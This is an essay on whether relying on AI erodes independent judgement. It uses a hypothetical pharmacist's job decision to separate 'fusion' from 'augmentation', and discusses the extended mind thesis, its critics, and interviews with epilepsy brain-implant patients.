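# Does deep reliance on AI erode independent judgement? Fusion and augmentation in human-AI thinking

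## What is the difference between using an AI and fusing with it?

People have long used notebooks, calculators and maps to save mental effort. AI systems that write fluent text now also take over summarising, arguing and choosing, which revives an old question in philosophy and psychology about how far someone can rely on something outside their own head and still be the one doing the thinking. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of people using the leading AI systems at 700 million or more a week, and lists writing, tutoring, problem-solving and information seeking among the everyday uses of chatbots. By July, *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (Torres, 2026) put ChatGPT alone at 900 million weekly users.

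Those numbers cover very different habits. Suppose a hospital pharmacist, Ruth, has a week to answer a job offer from a drug company in another city. She might ask an AI system to convert two pension schemes into comparable figures, find rents near the new office and work out her take-home pay. She then uses the figures to make the decision herself.

Or she might ask for the strongest case against going. The system produces five arguments. One depends on her wanting to manage people, which she doesn't, so she rejects it. Another is that she would never see a patient again. She hadn't thought of that, and it bothers her for two days. In the end she turns the job down and can tell her sister which argument persuaded her and which ones didn't.

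Or she pastes in the offer letter, asks whether to accept, and reads that she should, with four sensible-looking reasons. That evening she tells her sister that she has decided to go because it's the better move for her career. She believes this, but she took the reason from the AI's answer without asking herself whether it was true.

Getting the AI to do the pension sums is *cognitive offloading*, which means using something outside the head to reduce the mental work of a task. Evan Risko, who studies offloading at the University of Waterloo, told Pillay (2026), in *Are We Losing Our Minds to AI?*, that it is "starting to creep into the things we thought were cognitively ours". But Ruth offloads something in every version of her week, so offloading alone doesn't distinguish using an AI from fusing with it. The difference depends on whether she hands over the arithmetic, the search for considerations,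 or the verdict.

*Augmentation* is use of AI that improves a person's thinking while that person still does the judging. Ruth arguing with the case against the job is the clearest example, but the pension figures count too if they help her weigh the money properly. *Fusion* is reliance so close that the AI's output counts as the person's own conclusion without a separate act of judgement. The psychologists Shaw and Nave call the corresponding behaviour "cognitive surrender". The *judging subject* is the person who weighs reasons, accepts or rejects a claim, and answers for the result. On the evening when Ruth adopts the AI's verdict, she still answers for the result, since she will be the one paying rent in a strange city. She has also accepted a claim in a thin sense, but she hasn't weighed the reasons for it.

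Some cases are hard to classify. Suppose Ruth has spent a year checking an AI's pension calculations against a human adviser's, has never found an error, and now accepts a new figure without checking it. It seems wrong to call that fusion, because she judged the source, even if she didn't judge this figure. It is much less clear how far the same reasoning extends, for example to accepting the AI's advice on whether to leave her city.

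### Three claims inside one word

People who talk about fusing with AI may be making any of three claims. The metaphysical claim is that the AI becomes part of the person's mind, which draws on the "extended mind" thesis of the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. The epistemological claim is that the person no longer has their own grounds for what they believe. The psychological claim is that the person loses abilities. Each can be true while the other two are false, as Ruth's case can show.

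An AI could become part of someone's mind without weakening her independent judgement. For ten years Ruth has kept her notes in an AI assistant, including what she liked about past jobs and what she told friends at the time. It brings these up as readily as memory would. We can assume, for the sake of argument, that this makes it literally part of her memory. When she gets a job offer, she asks it what she hated about her last move, thinks the answer over, and decides for her own reasons. If the assistant vanished, she would decide about as well as she did before she had it.

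Ruth can lack grounds for a belief even when nothing else has changed. Suppose she asks a chatbot on a library computer which pension is better and believes the answer. If her sister asks why, she can say only that the chatbot picked it. Nobody would call the library computer part of her mind, and one afternoon of using it hasn't weakened her skills. The evening with the offer letter is a subtler case, because there Ruth can recite four reasons. But she would have recited four reasons for staying just as readily if those had appeared on the screen, so it is hard to see the reasons she recites as her grounds for anything.

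A person can also lose an ability without fusing with the AI. For five years Ruth has had an AI list considerations before every big decision, and she has weighed each one carefully and rejected plenty. Then her phone dies on the day the company wants its answer, and she can't think of any considerations herself. She has lost something, even though she did all the judging and the AI remained a separate tool. But it may not be the ability itself. Sam Gilbert, who researches cognition at University College London, pointed out to Pillay that an incentive to use a faculty is different from the capacity to use it. Maps gave people less reason to memorise routes, but people were still able to do it, and Ruth may likewise only be out of practice.

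Stories about AI tend to combine these claims. Pillay retells an internet fable from 2012 about a magic earring whose advice is always better than anything its wearer would have thought of. The wearer lives an unusually happy life, but after their death the parts of their brain associated with higher decision-making turn out to have withered. Most readers will find that disturbing, but it isn't obvious which part disturbs them. If the story would still seem wrong had the brain stayed intact and the wearer never used it to decide anything, then the objection isn't to lost ability. It can't be to bad advice either, since the advice in the fable is always good.

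Steven Shaw, who co-authored the work on cognitive surrender, offers one possible version of the objection. He is relaxed about relying on AI for structured tasks such as coding, where it is accurate, but he told Pillay that some questions in life have no right answer and people can only decide them for themselves. Ruth's choice involves both kinds of question. There is a correct figure for her pension, but there seems to be no right answer to whether a life without patients would suit her. Someone could reply that this too is a fact about her, and that a good enough AI might predict it better than she can. That reply has some force, but the AI's prediction still wouldn't be her decision.

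Careful writers also conflate the claims. Bengio and colleagues describe offloading as reducing a person's cognitive engagement "and therefore ability to act with autonomy". But less engagement with a task doesn't always mean less autonomy. When Ruth hands over the pension arithmetic, she engages less with arithmetic but is probably better able to decide about the job. (Bengio and colleagues also grant that offloading can free up mental resources, and they call the research on AI and critical thinking nascent.) Clark links the metaphysical claim to greater user involvement. He suggested to Pillay that people who regard AI as part of themselves will feel a stake in how it works, unlike people who regard it as somewhere to dump tasks. He offers no measurements to support this hope about attitudes, but it shows that someone can believe in a joined mind and expect it to improve judgement.

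The claims may still be causally related. A habit of taking conclusions on trust could well weaken the skill of reaching them, and someone without that skill will have a harder time finding their own reasons next time.

### From writing to "the merge"

The worry is at least as old as Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which Socrates tells a story about the invention of writing. The god Theuth presents writing to Thamus, king of Egypt, as a remedy that will improve people's memory and make them wiser. Thamus replies that an inventor is poorly placed to judge his own invention. He says that people who rely on writing will stop practising their memory and grow forgetful, and that they will read a great deal without instruction and seem to know things they don't. Thamus is making both the psychological claim and the epistemological claim. He also rejects the metaphysical one, since he calls the written marks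 external and no part of the people who use them. He offers no evidence, and Phaedrus teases Socrates for making the story up.

Socrates also complains that a written text only repeats the same words when someone questions it. That is less true of a chatbot than of a scroll. If Ruth presses an AI system on its reasons, she can get a new answer each time, and this objection no longer applies.

In *An Answer to the Question*, his 1784 essay on enlightenment, Kant defined immaturity as the inability to use one's own understanding without another person's guidance. His examples are relying on a book in place of one's own understanding, a spiritual adviser in place of one's conscience, and a doctor to judge one's diet, so that anyone who can pay need not think. Kant also explains how having no grounds leads to having no ability. People grow fond of their immaturity, he writes, until it is almost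 second nature and they really are incapable, for the time being, of using their understanding, because nobody ever let them try. He thought they would recover after a few falls, like someone learning to walk. Kant is describing people who never acquired an ability. Ruth made plenty of decisions before chatbots existed, so her risk would be *deskilling*, the loss of an ability she already had.

Kant blames laziness and cowardice, but this diagnosis only makes sense where a person's own understanding is adequate. His example of the doctor is odd, because doctors do know more about diet than most patients, and listening to one isn't cowardly. Kant allows a person to put off enlightening himself for a limited time on matters he ought to know about, but forbids him to renounce it altogether. That still doesn't settle what Ruth should do when an AI has more knowledge of the drug industry than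 she does.

With computers, engineers could choose how to divide the work. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) took as his model the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, neither of which can survive without the other. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and evaluate the results. Machines would do the routine work that prepares the way for a decision. Licklider thought this would leave plenty for the machines because he had logged his own working hours in the spring and summer of 1957, and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He spent hours plotting graphs whose meaning was obvious once he had them. He spent several more converting six sets of measurements into comparable form, and then needed only a few seconds to see what they showed. He admitted that this was a sample of one, but if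 it is roughly typical, a person could offload most of the working day without handing over any judgement.

Some of Licklider's other remarks fit this division less well. He wrote that people would supply the goals "at least in the early years", and he expected machines eventually to outdo the human brain at most of what it does. He noticed that some systems of his day already kept human operators mainly to do what nobody had managed to automate. He also thought that in many operations the human and machine contributions would blend too completely to separate neatly, for instance when the computer suggests a course of action that matches the person's own intuition. That last case makes it hard to define fusion precisely. If Ruth was already leaning towards the job and the AI recommends it, she may have judged the option for herself or only found agreement, and she might not be able to tell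 which.

Engelbart's *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) defined augmentation as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, gain the comprehension they need, and derive solutions. He imagined an architect working with a computer "clerk". The architect thinks to check for glare, and the computer calculates that one window will throw it onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. If the computer had instead produced a finished design for him to sign, he would have had a solution, perhaps a better one, but no more comprehension. Engelbart's definition includes a mixture of better comprehension and better solutions, so it doesn't quite settle whether that architect is augmented. If we also require that the person still does the judging, he is not. Engelbart also counted training among the means of augmentation, alongside artifacts, language and method, so a tool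 that eroded its user's skill would damage part of the system he wanted to improve.

Koon (2025), in *A Beautiful Mind*, applies this idea to present-day AI. He wants tools to be "pre-conclusive", meaning they help with the reasoning but leave the conclusion to the person, for example by supplying evidence for and against a judgement the person has already formed. He contrasts this with AI that recommends an answer and then defends it. He fears that the pace of change, the growing competence of AI and the opacity of its reasoning will together push people to acquiesce. This distinction is between tools, though, while fusion happens to a person. Ruth can examine a flat recommendation critically, and she can also read a balanced list of arguments and accept whichever comes first.

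Talk of merging has a different origin. Ray Kurzweil predicted in a 2005 book that humans and computers would essentially merge around 2045, as Fortune (2026) recounts. In his 2017 post *The Merge*, Sam Altman, who leads OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote that the merge had already started. He said it could take the form of electrodes in the brain, which companies such as Neuralink pursue, or of everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot. Friendship with a chatbot needs no literal joining of minds, so "merge" already has more than one meaning. Altman argues that merging would help humanity survive, because two species that both want to dominate will come into conflict and would be better off on one team. He doesn't discuss who would do the judging on that team. Part of his evidence that the merge has begun is that search engines "decide what we think", and if that were literally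 true, it would describe people who had stopped judging. He complains about this loss of control in the same post, but also calls a merge probably the best case for humanity.

*Humanity's Next Leap*, a 2024 essay from Hyperdimensional, welcomes fusion with AI and uses "fusion" and "augmentation" interchangeably. Its main historical example is writing, which it treats as an early step in the fusion of tool and toolmaker. Writing, it argues, let people look at their earlier thoughts and so follow chains of reasoning too long to hold in memory. If that is right, it is a good answer to Thamus. It also describes augmentation, because a person who can reread a thought is better able to reject it.

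On 1 May 2026 Altman wrote that OpenAI wants to build tools to "augment and elevate people". Torres, a philosopher and a fierce critic of the merge, contrasts this with his earlier statements, including a 2016 remark that he would love to have his brain uploaded and a line from 2025 that "the merge happens slowly". It's fair to point out the inconsistency, but Torres links the three claims as closely as any enthusiast does. Torres argues that students who outsource critical thinking to AI are becoming dependent on it even for simple tasks, and so are "essentially" merging with it, to the point where losing access might feel like serious but reversible brain damage. The dependence may well be real, and Torres has some classroom evidence that students hand over whole assignments. But a student who can't write an essay without ChatGPT has the same problem whether or not ChatGPT is part of her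 mind. To show that it is, Torres would need a test for what counts as part of a mind, and heavy use alone doesn't seem enough.

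## Can an AI system be part of a person's mind?

Heavy use doesn't make something part of a person's mind, but Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued in *The extended mind* that things outside the body can be literal parts of one, and tried to say which things qualify. This *extended mind* thesis has had critics ever since, and even Clark and Chalmers didn't hold it equally firmly. According to a footnote, they listed their names in order of degree of belief.

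### From Tetris to Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers begin their argument with the computer game Tetris, where a player must judge whether a falling shape will fit a gap. She can rotate the shape in her imagination, which takes about a second, or press a button to rotate it on the screen, which takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, who calculated these times, found that players often press the button to find out whether the shape fits, and not only to put it in position. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as a computer does. The implant's work seems clearly to be part of her thinking. The button does the same job from outside her skull, and it would beg the question to disqualify it for being outside.

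The general rule behind this is the *parity principle*. If part of the world does something that we would readily call part of a cognitive process "were it done in the head", then it is part of the cognitive process. The rule applies whether or not the thing resembles a brain or the person is conscious of what it does. It needs a qualification, because a person can be separated from her calculator but not from her brain. Clark and Chalmers reply that the coupling must be reliable, meaning that the resource is generally there when the person needs it. Brains aren't perfectly reliable either, since people sleep and get drunk.

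Someone could accept this about processing and still hold that beliefs are in the head. So Clark and Chalmers describe two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga thinks for a moment, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down what he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He looks up the address and goes there too. We would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she called it to mind, and Clark and Chalmers want to say the same of Otto before he opened the notebook. They think that explaining his walk by a belief that the address is in the notebook adds a pointless step, as it would to explain Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory. They also imagine a Twin Otto, identical to Otto from the skin inwards, who once wrote down 51st Street by mistake.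 He walks to 51st Street, and on their view he believes that the museum is there, so his belief differs from Otto's because of what is in his notebook.

Four features of Otto's case persuade Clark and Chalmers that his notebook holds some of his beliefs. The notebook is a constant in his life, and he rarely acts without consulting it when it has relevant information. He can access the information easily, and he automatically endorses it when he finds it. He also consciously endorsed it at some point in the past, which is why it is there. They are unsure whether past endorsement is necessary, because people can perhaps acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering. They consider the other three features crucial, but a case may have them only to some degree, and then there may be no definite answer. In 1998 they expected the Internet to lack several of these features, unless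 the user was unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them, and trusting.

### An assistant that remembers

That exception probably covers more people now than it did then. Ruth's AI assistant, with its ten years of notes, looks like a talking version of Otto's notebook. But it also produces claims she never entered, and these may be harder to count as part of her mind than the notes are.

Constancy depends on Ruth's habits. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 31 per cent of American adults reported interacting with AI several times a day. Otto's standard is higher, because he hardly ever acts without consulting his notebook. Someone who consults an assistant ten times a day and answers everything else out of her own head doesn't meet it. Ruth might meet it on some subjects, such as what she thought of her past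 jobs, but not on others. Clark and Chalmers allow for this variation between subjects. They suggest that a waiter could hold a regular customer's beliefs about the customer's favourite meals.

Easy access seems the simplest condition to satisfy, since the assistant is on her phone. An occasional outage is no worse than Otto being without his notebook in the shower. But unlike a notebook, an assistant selects from what it has stored and rephrases it, so two wordings of a question may bring up different things. Clark and Chalmers say they would hesitate to ascribe a belief to someone who struggled to retrieve it and only sometimes succeeded. How much this matters will vary between products.

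Parsell (2006) regards automatic endorsement as the most critical condition, because a state that someone endorses by default is on a par with information inside her head. Ruth may well treat her stored notes this way, but new answers are different. Margondai and colleagues cite evidence from 2024 that language models' stated confidence is mostly between 80 and 100 per cent, whether or not their answers are right. (Newer models may do better.) Output like this needs checking, so they conclude that a well-used language model is "consulted, not extended". This seems right, but the condition concerns what a person does with the output, and a careless user endorses it automatically. If the condition is necessary, the people whose minds extend into their chatbots will tend to be those who check the output least.

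The notes and the new claims differ most clearly on past endorsement. Ruth dictated the notes, so they meet this condition. But the assistant may have saved inferences about her that she has never seen, such as that she dislikes risk, so she hasn't endorsed those. She also can't have already endorsed a new argument for taking a job.

Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether past endorsement is necessary, so a defender of AI extension could drop that condition. But then, if Ruth consults her assistant about everything, gets answers easily and always accepts them, she already believes whatever it would tell her, just as Otto believes the address before he looks it up. She would have beliefs about the rainfall in Bolivia, and about whether to leave her city, before she had asked about either. Philosophers call this sort of overextension "cognitive bloat". It seems a good reason to require past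 endorsement for AI, whatever we decide about subliminal perception.

So the assistant's notes could plausibly pass every test, while its new claims shouldn't count as things Ruth already believes. Those claims might still contribute to her thinking, as the Tetris button does even though nobody has endorsed it. *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2024) proposes a category for this, halfway between creation that a person directs from within and processes that extend outside her. Suppose Ruth begins an email declining the job, the AI completes her sentence, and she keeps half of it. It would be strange to call the sentence simply hers, though nearly as strange to say that somebody else wrote it.

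According to Margondai and colleagues, *ChatGPT, extended* (Smart, Clowes and Clark, 2025) describes a different connection, a convergence between the extended mind thesis and "retrieval-augmented" systems, which look things up in an outside store before answering. The likeness is real, but here the language model is in Otto's position and the store is its notebook. It doesn't follow that either the model or the store is part of Ruth's mind.

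### Causes, systems and scaffolding

Many philosophers deny that even Otto's notebook is part of his mind. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa think the thesis confuses being causally coupled to something with being part of it. A treadmill affects a runner's heart rate, and she adjusts the treadmill in turn, but the treadmill isn't part of her circulatory system. In their view, Otto's regular interaction with his notebook doesn't make the notebook part of his thinking either.

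*Rethinking Human-AI interactions through the maintainability* (Oliveira, 2025) recounts Clark's reply that he and Chalmers never claimed that being connected to a mind is enough to make something part of it. On Clark's view, no part of a cognitive system, whether a neuron or a notebook, is cognitive by itself; it becomes cognitive through its role in the whole. Similarly, a treadmill isn't part of anyone's circulation, but a machine that pumps a patient's blood during surgery arguably is. This reply answers the charge of a simple fallacy but leaves open which roles count as cognitive.

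Adams and Aizawa hold that cognition requires content that doesn't derive its meaning from elsewhere, while ink on a page has meaning only because people use it to mean something. Clark replies that a cognitive system can mix both kinds of content. Language models complicate the dispute, because philosophers disagree about whether a model's internal states mean anything in their own right. If they do, the AI might qualify as a thinker, but that would make it seem more like Ruth's colleague than part of Ruth. Clark and Chalmers wouldn't think this stops it from being part of her mind. They think that in an unusually interdependent couple, one partner's beliefs could do for the other what the notebook does for Otto, though many people who accept the notebook example will hesitate to accept this one.

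Robert Rupert objected in a 2004 paper that psychologists need to explain the integrated set of abilities a person brings to different tasks, such as a memory test and a driving test, even when she has different tools for each. He defends the more modest view that thinking depends heavily on outside tools but takes place inside the organism. Rupert also points out that human memory has features that notebooks lack. For instance, people remember material better when they have produced it themselves, and old associations interfere with new ones. In *The Write Kind of Memory*, Popple (2026) makes a related case against the Otto example, arguing that biological memory reconstructs what it recalls and regulates its own reliability.

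A defender can say that these details are too fine to matter, since we would still credit a Martian with memory if it lacked our quirks. Other defenders don't rely on likeness at all. *Enacting Media* describes a "second wave" of extended mind theory, which holds that outer resources matter because they complement the brain. This suits AI better than the parity principle does, because Ruth mostly wants her assistant to do things she can't do in her head. But it gives up the parity principle's simple test. If an outside resource needn't do anything that a brain might do, it is harder to explain why a surveyor's report or a good library isn't part of her mind too. Rupert's emphasis on persistence might also support counting Ruth's assistant as part of her mind if it stayed with her for decades, but not if she replaced it every year.

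Kim Sterelny agrees that people lean on their surroundings to think, but prefers to call most of those surroundings scaffolding. He regards Otto's notebook as a special case, because it is private and Otto has fitted it to himself. Most of what people think with, such as language and maps, is shared, and other people may have an interest in misleading those who rely on it. It makes sense to be somewhat wary of a public source, whereas nobody else normally has access to Ruth's memory. Clark and Chalmers reply that the mere possibility of tampering doesn't disqualify the notebook, since a surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain and we don't conclude from this that she has no beliefs. This is fair for a notebook in Otto's pocket, but companies routinely alter commercial AI systems.

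In *The ethics of extension*, Will Stronge (2026), who runs the Autonomy Institute think tank, says he thinks the extended mind thesis makes company control a much bigger ethical problem. He asks what it means to pay monthly rent for part of one's own mind and to find advertisements in it. He quotes Chalmers's remark that if the thesis is right, stealing someone's smartphone is more like assault than theft. Noller (2025) collects similar worries in *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction*. One is Slaby's concept of "mind invasion", in which technologies and institutions shape people's feelings and conduct from outside, often against their earlier inclinations. Haraldsen adds that older memory aids served their users' goals, while many digital systems also serve a company's goals, which can conflict with the user's.

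Stronge's remedy is public or cooperative ownership and AI systems that run locally under their users' control. The case for this doesn't really depend on whether an AI system is part of a person's mind. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that even if a system is only scaffolding, disrupting it while someone is reasoning with it needs a justification proportionate to the disruption. Ownership also wouldn't settle whether Ruth is judging, since Otto owns his notebook and still doesn't check it.

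### Accepting without checking

Even if the extended mind thesis survives all these objections, automatic endorsement, the condition that would make an AI part of Ruth's mind, raises a different problem. Someone who endorses a claim automatically doesn't weigh any reasons for it, which looks very much like fusion.

In *What 'Extended Me' Knows*, Clark describes a version of this problem as a dilemma. The more a device seems to be part of a person's mind, the less it seems to be something the person can use skillfully to get at the truth. If Otto checks his notebook for errors, he is treating it as an instrument, but if he never checks it, it is hard to give him credit for being careful. Clark's solution relies on processes below the level of conscious thought, which he calls sub-personal epistemic hygiene. He draws on the theory that the brain constantly predicts what will happen next. Such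 a brain could detect when a source proves unreliable and rely on it less, without the person deciding to check anything.

This is plausible for addresses, because a wrong one takes Otto to the wrong building. It is less plausible when mistakes are hard to notice. If an AI tells Ruth that the move would suit her, she may never find out how the alternative would have gone. The answer may also feel right for bad reasons. Adhikari (2026) suggests in *Doom Researching* that users mistake the fluency of an AI's answer for truth, or for their own understanding. After spending hours questioning AI systems while working on a thesis, Adhikari had a vivid sense of having done research but little ability to explain it without help. One person's experience doesn't establish how common this is, but if it is even fairly common, a brain that relies on a feeling that something is wrong will miss many errors.

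In *Extending Minds with Generative AI*, a 2025 paper in Nature Communications, Clark argues that humans have always built hybrid thinking systems out of brains and tools, and that AI continues this normal process. He thinks AI calls for *extended cognitive hygiene*, an idea Adhikari also takes up, which roughly means that the person must be good at judging what to trust and when. This advice is sensible but hard to reconcile with the 1998 conditions. If Ruth scrutinises every answer, she no longer endorses any of them automatically, so under those conditions the AI stops being part of her mind as she gets better at using it.

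One way to combine automatic endorsement with careful checking is to check the source instead of each answer, as Ruth did when she spent a year checking pension calculations. She endorses each new figure automatically, but on the basis of an earlier judgement that she can reconsider.

Clark's later work reduces the conditions to three, which Oliveira calls reliability, trustworthiness and accessibility. Oliveira similarly wants to add a fourth, *maintainability*, which requires the person to keep evaluating whether the resource still meets the other three and to remove it from the system if it doesn't. Otherwise she would have assessed it only once, when she first adopted it. Oliveira adds this condition now because AI, unlike a notebook, isn't passive. Oliveira's example is music recommendation, which can change listeners' tastes even though nobody designed it to.

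However, Oliveira also defines trustworthiness as more or less automatic acceptance, without much critical scrutiny, and never explains how this fits with constant evaluation. Such acceptance is compatible with an occasional review of the source, but some of Oliveira's wording implies a review at every use, which would rule it out.

Another problem is who does the evaluating. Oliveira gives the job to the biological part of the system. But Clark and Chalmers concluded that Otto is best understood as a biological organism and its external resources together, so the evaluator would be only a part of Otto, overseeing the rest. A reviewer of Oliveira's paper asked what happens if the AI takes over the evaluation. Oliveira answers that designers must subordinate the AI to the human and build in an off switch before anyone couples with it, and that people should hold back until they understand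 AI better. These precautions address control of the AI, but an off switch wouldn't help Ruth tell a good answer from a bad one.

A more direct reply to the whole difficulty is that people also accept their own memories unchecked. Ruth remembers hating her last move and relies on that memory without checking it. If accepting something unchecked always stopped a person from being a judge, nobody could ever have judged anything, because nobody can weigh one thing without taking many others for granted. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen treats this kind of unquestioning attitude as one form of trust. Otto loses little by accepting the museum's address automatically, and he still decides for himself whether the exhibition is worth the trip.

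This reply works well for Ruth's notes, but less well for claims that are new to her. Her memory mostly returns things she once saw, heard or worked out, even if it reconstructs them, while an AI can give her a conclusion she has never considered. *The extended hollowed mind* makes a similar distinction, arguing that comparisons with older tools are apt when people offload retrieval or routine procedures, but mislead when AI does the synthesis, argument and evaluation. A hunch can be just as unexpected as an AI's conclusion, but if Ruth had a sudden hunch that she should leave her city, she would presumably think it over. We don't normally count a hunch as someone's conclusion just because it occurred to them.

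The comparison with memory is weaker still because an assistant can change overnight. The company behind Ruth's assistant could replace the underlying model, and the new one might draw a different lesson from the same notes. If her beliefs included whatever the assistant would tell her, then the reasoning about Twin Otto implies that she would wake up with different beliefs. She would have no new evidence, and she couldn't tell her sister what had changed her mind. Memories change too, but usually gradually, and no company revises them for all its customers at once. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe something that another person had written into his notebook, and they leave the question open. If a person must have endorsed something in the past for it to count as a belief, then Otto wouldn't believe it, and Ruth wouldn't wake up with different beliefs.

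None of this refutes the extended mind thesis. But even if the thesis is true and Ruth's assistant qualifies, we still wouldn't know whether she judged the job offer. Clark and Chalmers argue that a belief can be inside or outside the head, and the same goes for an unexamined belief. Inga may have absorbed a prejudice from her parents at six and never thought about it since. It is in her head and is certainly her belief, but she has never judged it. If the assistant is part of Ruth's mind, a verdict she takes from it unexamined is hers in the way that the prejudice is Inga's. If the assistant isn't part of her mind, she can still weigh its advice as she would a friend's. So a proposal to treat AI as part of the self, such as Gutoreva and colleagues' *AI as Part of Self*, needs a separate account of what it takes for a person to judge something.

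## What have people with brain implants reported about merging with a device?

In November 2010, surgeons placed an experimental device on the surface of Rita Leggett's brain to predict her seizures. Leggett was a 49-year-old Australian with lifelong epilepsy. Three years later, the company that made the device ran out of money, and surgeons removed it. "We became one," she said afterwards in the New Yorker article *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?*. Her account deserves careful attention because most discussion of merging with machines is about the future, and she thinks she has already done it.

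### What the device did

The company was NeuroVista, from Seattle, and fifteen patients received its device. Leggett's surgeon laid a silicone strip studded with sixteen electrodes across her brain and ran wires down her neck to a unit in her chest. That unit sent recordings of her brain activity to a box the size of two flip phones, which she carried with her. Computers in a lab first had to learn which patterns preceded her own seizures, and this took about half a dozen of them. From then on the box showed a red light and beeped when a seizure was likely. (She found the beep too loud and turned it off.)

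The first warning came while she was at the hairdresser. The researchers had told her to expect about fifteen minutes' notice, which was enough for her to get home and into bed. Later she took anti-seizure medication whenever the red light came on, and her seizures, which had come every week or so, stopped. The device was remarkably effective for only three of the ten patients who completed the trial.

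The electrodes recorded activity in Leggett's brain but sent nothing back into it. She saw the device's warnings as she would see a text message, so in that respect it was no more intimate than Ruth's phone. But unlike the phone's, its advice was based on readings from Leggett's brain and concerned what her brain was about to do.

### Six patients

After the trial, the philosopher Frederic Gilbert and his colleagues interviewed six of the fifteen patients, five in person for about an hour each and one by email (Gilbert, Cook et al., *Embodiment and Estrangement*, 2017). Four said the device had given them more confidence or control. Patient 1 felt able to push on with what he wanted to do, but he didn't think the device had changed him as a person. Patient 4 ignored the warnings and wouldn't call the technology an integral part of the self.

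Only Patient 6 described merging with the device. She said it was "like an alien at first", then like a teddy bear that was always there, and in the end "it was me, it became me". She is almost certainly Leggett, the sixth patient Gilbert reached, who used nearly the same words.

Patient 3 had the opposite experience. Her device was "always beeping and always red", which made her feel that she had no control, and she became depressed. Her account closely matches that of Hannah Galvin, who joined the trial at 22 and told the New Yorker that it felt as if someone else were inside her head. Galvin's device was correctly predicting as many as a hundred tiny seizures a day, which neither she nor her doctors had known she was having.

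Gilbert and colleagues explain the contrast by what each woman thought of her illness beforehand. Patient 6 saw epilepsy as an opponent, so she welcomed a device that helped her against it. Patient 3 had never regarded herself as epileptic, and the warnings contradicted that view all day. This is plausible, but a simpler explanation is that the warnings were more useful to Patient 6. Someone whose warning light comes on once a week can go home and lie down, but there isn't much she can do if it is on most of the day.

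Six interviews are too few to show how common any of these reactions is, as Gilbert and colleagues acknowledge. Gilbert also first contacted Leggett in 2015, two years after she lost the device, so she was describing something she missed. Patients may also misjudge their own abilities. Patient 6 said that with the device "nothing could stop me", which Gilbert and colleagues treat as a distorted view of what she could do. Her feeling of union seems genuine, but whether the device was part of her mind would depend on something like Clark and Chalmers's conditions.

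Other users describe the experience less dramatically. The Economist's *What does a brain-computer interface feel like?* quotes Mr O'Keefe, whose brain is linked directly to his computer. Asked whether he felt enhanced, he replied that he was "just a bloke who got involved in a process".

### Who decided, and who ended it

Leggett felt joined to her device and still made her own decisions. The red light meant that a seizure was likely, but she decided whether to finish the haircut. Patient 6 said the device let her make decisions without worrying about what might happen, and that she made better ones, but nobody measured whether she did. Patient 4 ignored the device, which is firmer evidence that it left the decision to the patient.

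Leggett took a pill whenever the light went red, so the device arguably decided when she took her medication. She couldn't check each warning, because if no seizure followed, either the medication had worked or the alarm had been false. But she could see that her weekly seizures had stopped, which gave her a good reason to keep following the warnings. Like Ruth after a year of checking pension calculations, she judged the source and could have changed her mind about it. If this is right, feeling strongly united with a device doesn't show that a person has stopped using their own judgement.

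Leggett's experience doesn't show that people could merge with a chatbot just as safely. Her device made one kind of prediction about one kind of event. It gave her no reasons or opinions, and it had no bearing on what she ought to want. An AI system can give Ruth a prediction about the new job, an argument for taking it and a reply to her doubts, but she will have nothing like Leggett's weekly seizures to show her whether the advice is any good. Leggett's case also leaves open whether someone who felt at one with a source like that would still argue with it.

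Many more people have implants for deep brain stimulation, which uses electrical current to treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease. These implants don't give patients advice. According to the New Yorker article, a French team reported in 2006 that 65 per cent of patients had seen a marriage or relationship break down within two years of receiving an implant, and that 64 per cent wanted to leave their careers. One said he felt like RoboCop, under remote control. The figures don't show that the stimulation controlled these decisions, though. Gilbert suspects that some couples had built their relationship around the illness, and a person who recovers may have good reasons to leave.

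Leggett's union with her device ended for financial reasons unrelated to her judgement. NeuroVista had spent seventy million dollars and couldn't find more investors. Without the company, nobody would be there to help if the battery ran out, a lead broke or the wound became infected. The researchers let her keep the device as long as they could. Six years after it was removed, she wept when the New Yorker's reporter asked about it, and said, "I miss my device." Otto could lose his notebook too, but he could still use it if its manufacturer went out of business. Anyone whose thinking depends on a device that a company has to maintain faces the same risk as Leggett, whether the device is inside or outside the body.

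*How I became myself after merging with a computer*, a 2023 paper that Gilbert wrote with the ethicist Marcello Ienca and others, makes the much stronger claim that the company had created a new person and that removing the device ended her existence. Whether that could be literally true depends on what a person is.

### Could merging end the person?

The philosopher Susan Schneider worries that a person who merges with AI might cease to exist in the process. She makes this argument in *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (Nautilus, 2019), an extract from her book *Artificial You*. Nobody knows whether a microchip can support consciousness. If it can't, someone who replaces the parts of her brain responsible for consciousness with chips will stop being conscious, even if she goes on talking as before. Even if chips can support consciousness, Schneider thinks that after too many changes the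 person who remains may be somebody else, in which case the original person has died without anyone noticing.

How worrying this is depends on the correct theory of personal identity. Schneider discusses three:

- *Brain-based materialism* holds that a person is essentially her body and brain. Her thinking can't move to another material, so replacing her brain with silicon would end her.
- The *psychological continuity theory* holds that she is essentially her memories and her overall psychological configuration. She could survive in silicon if that configuration survived.
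- On the *no-self view* there was never a person there to survive. Someone who believes this might want to enhance herself anyway, for instance because she values having more intelligence in the universe.

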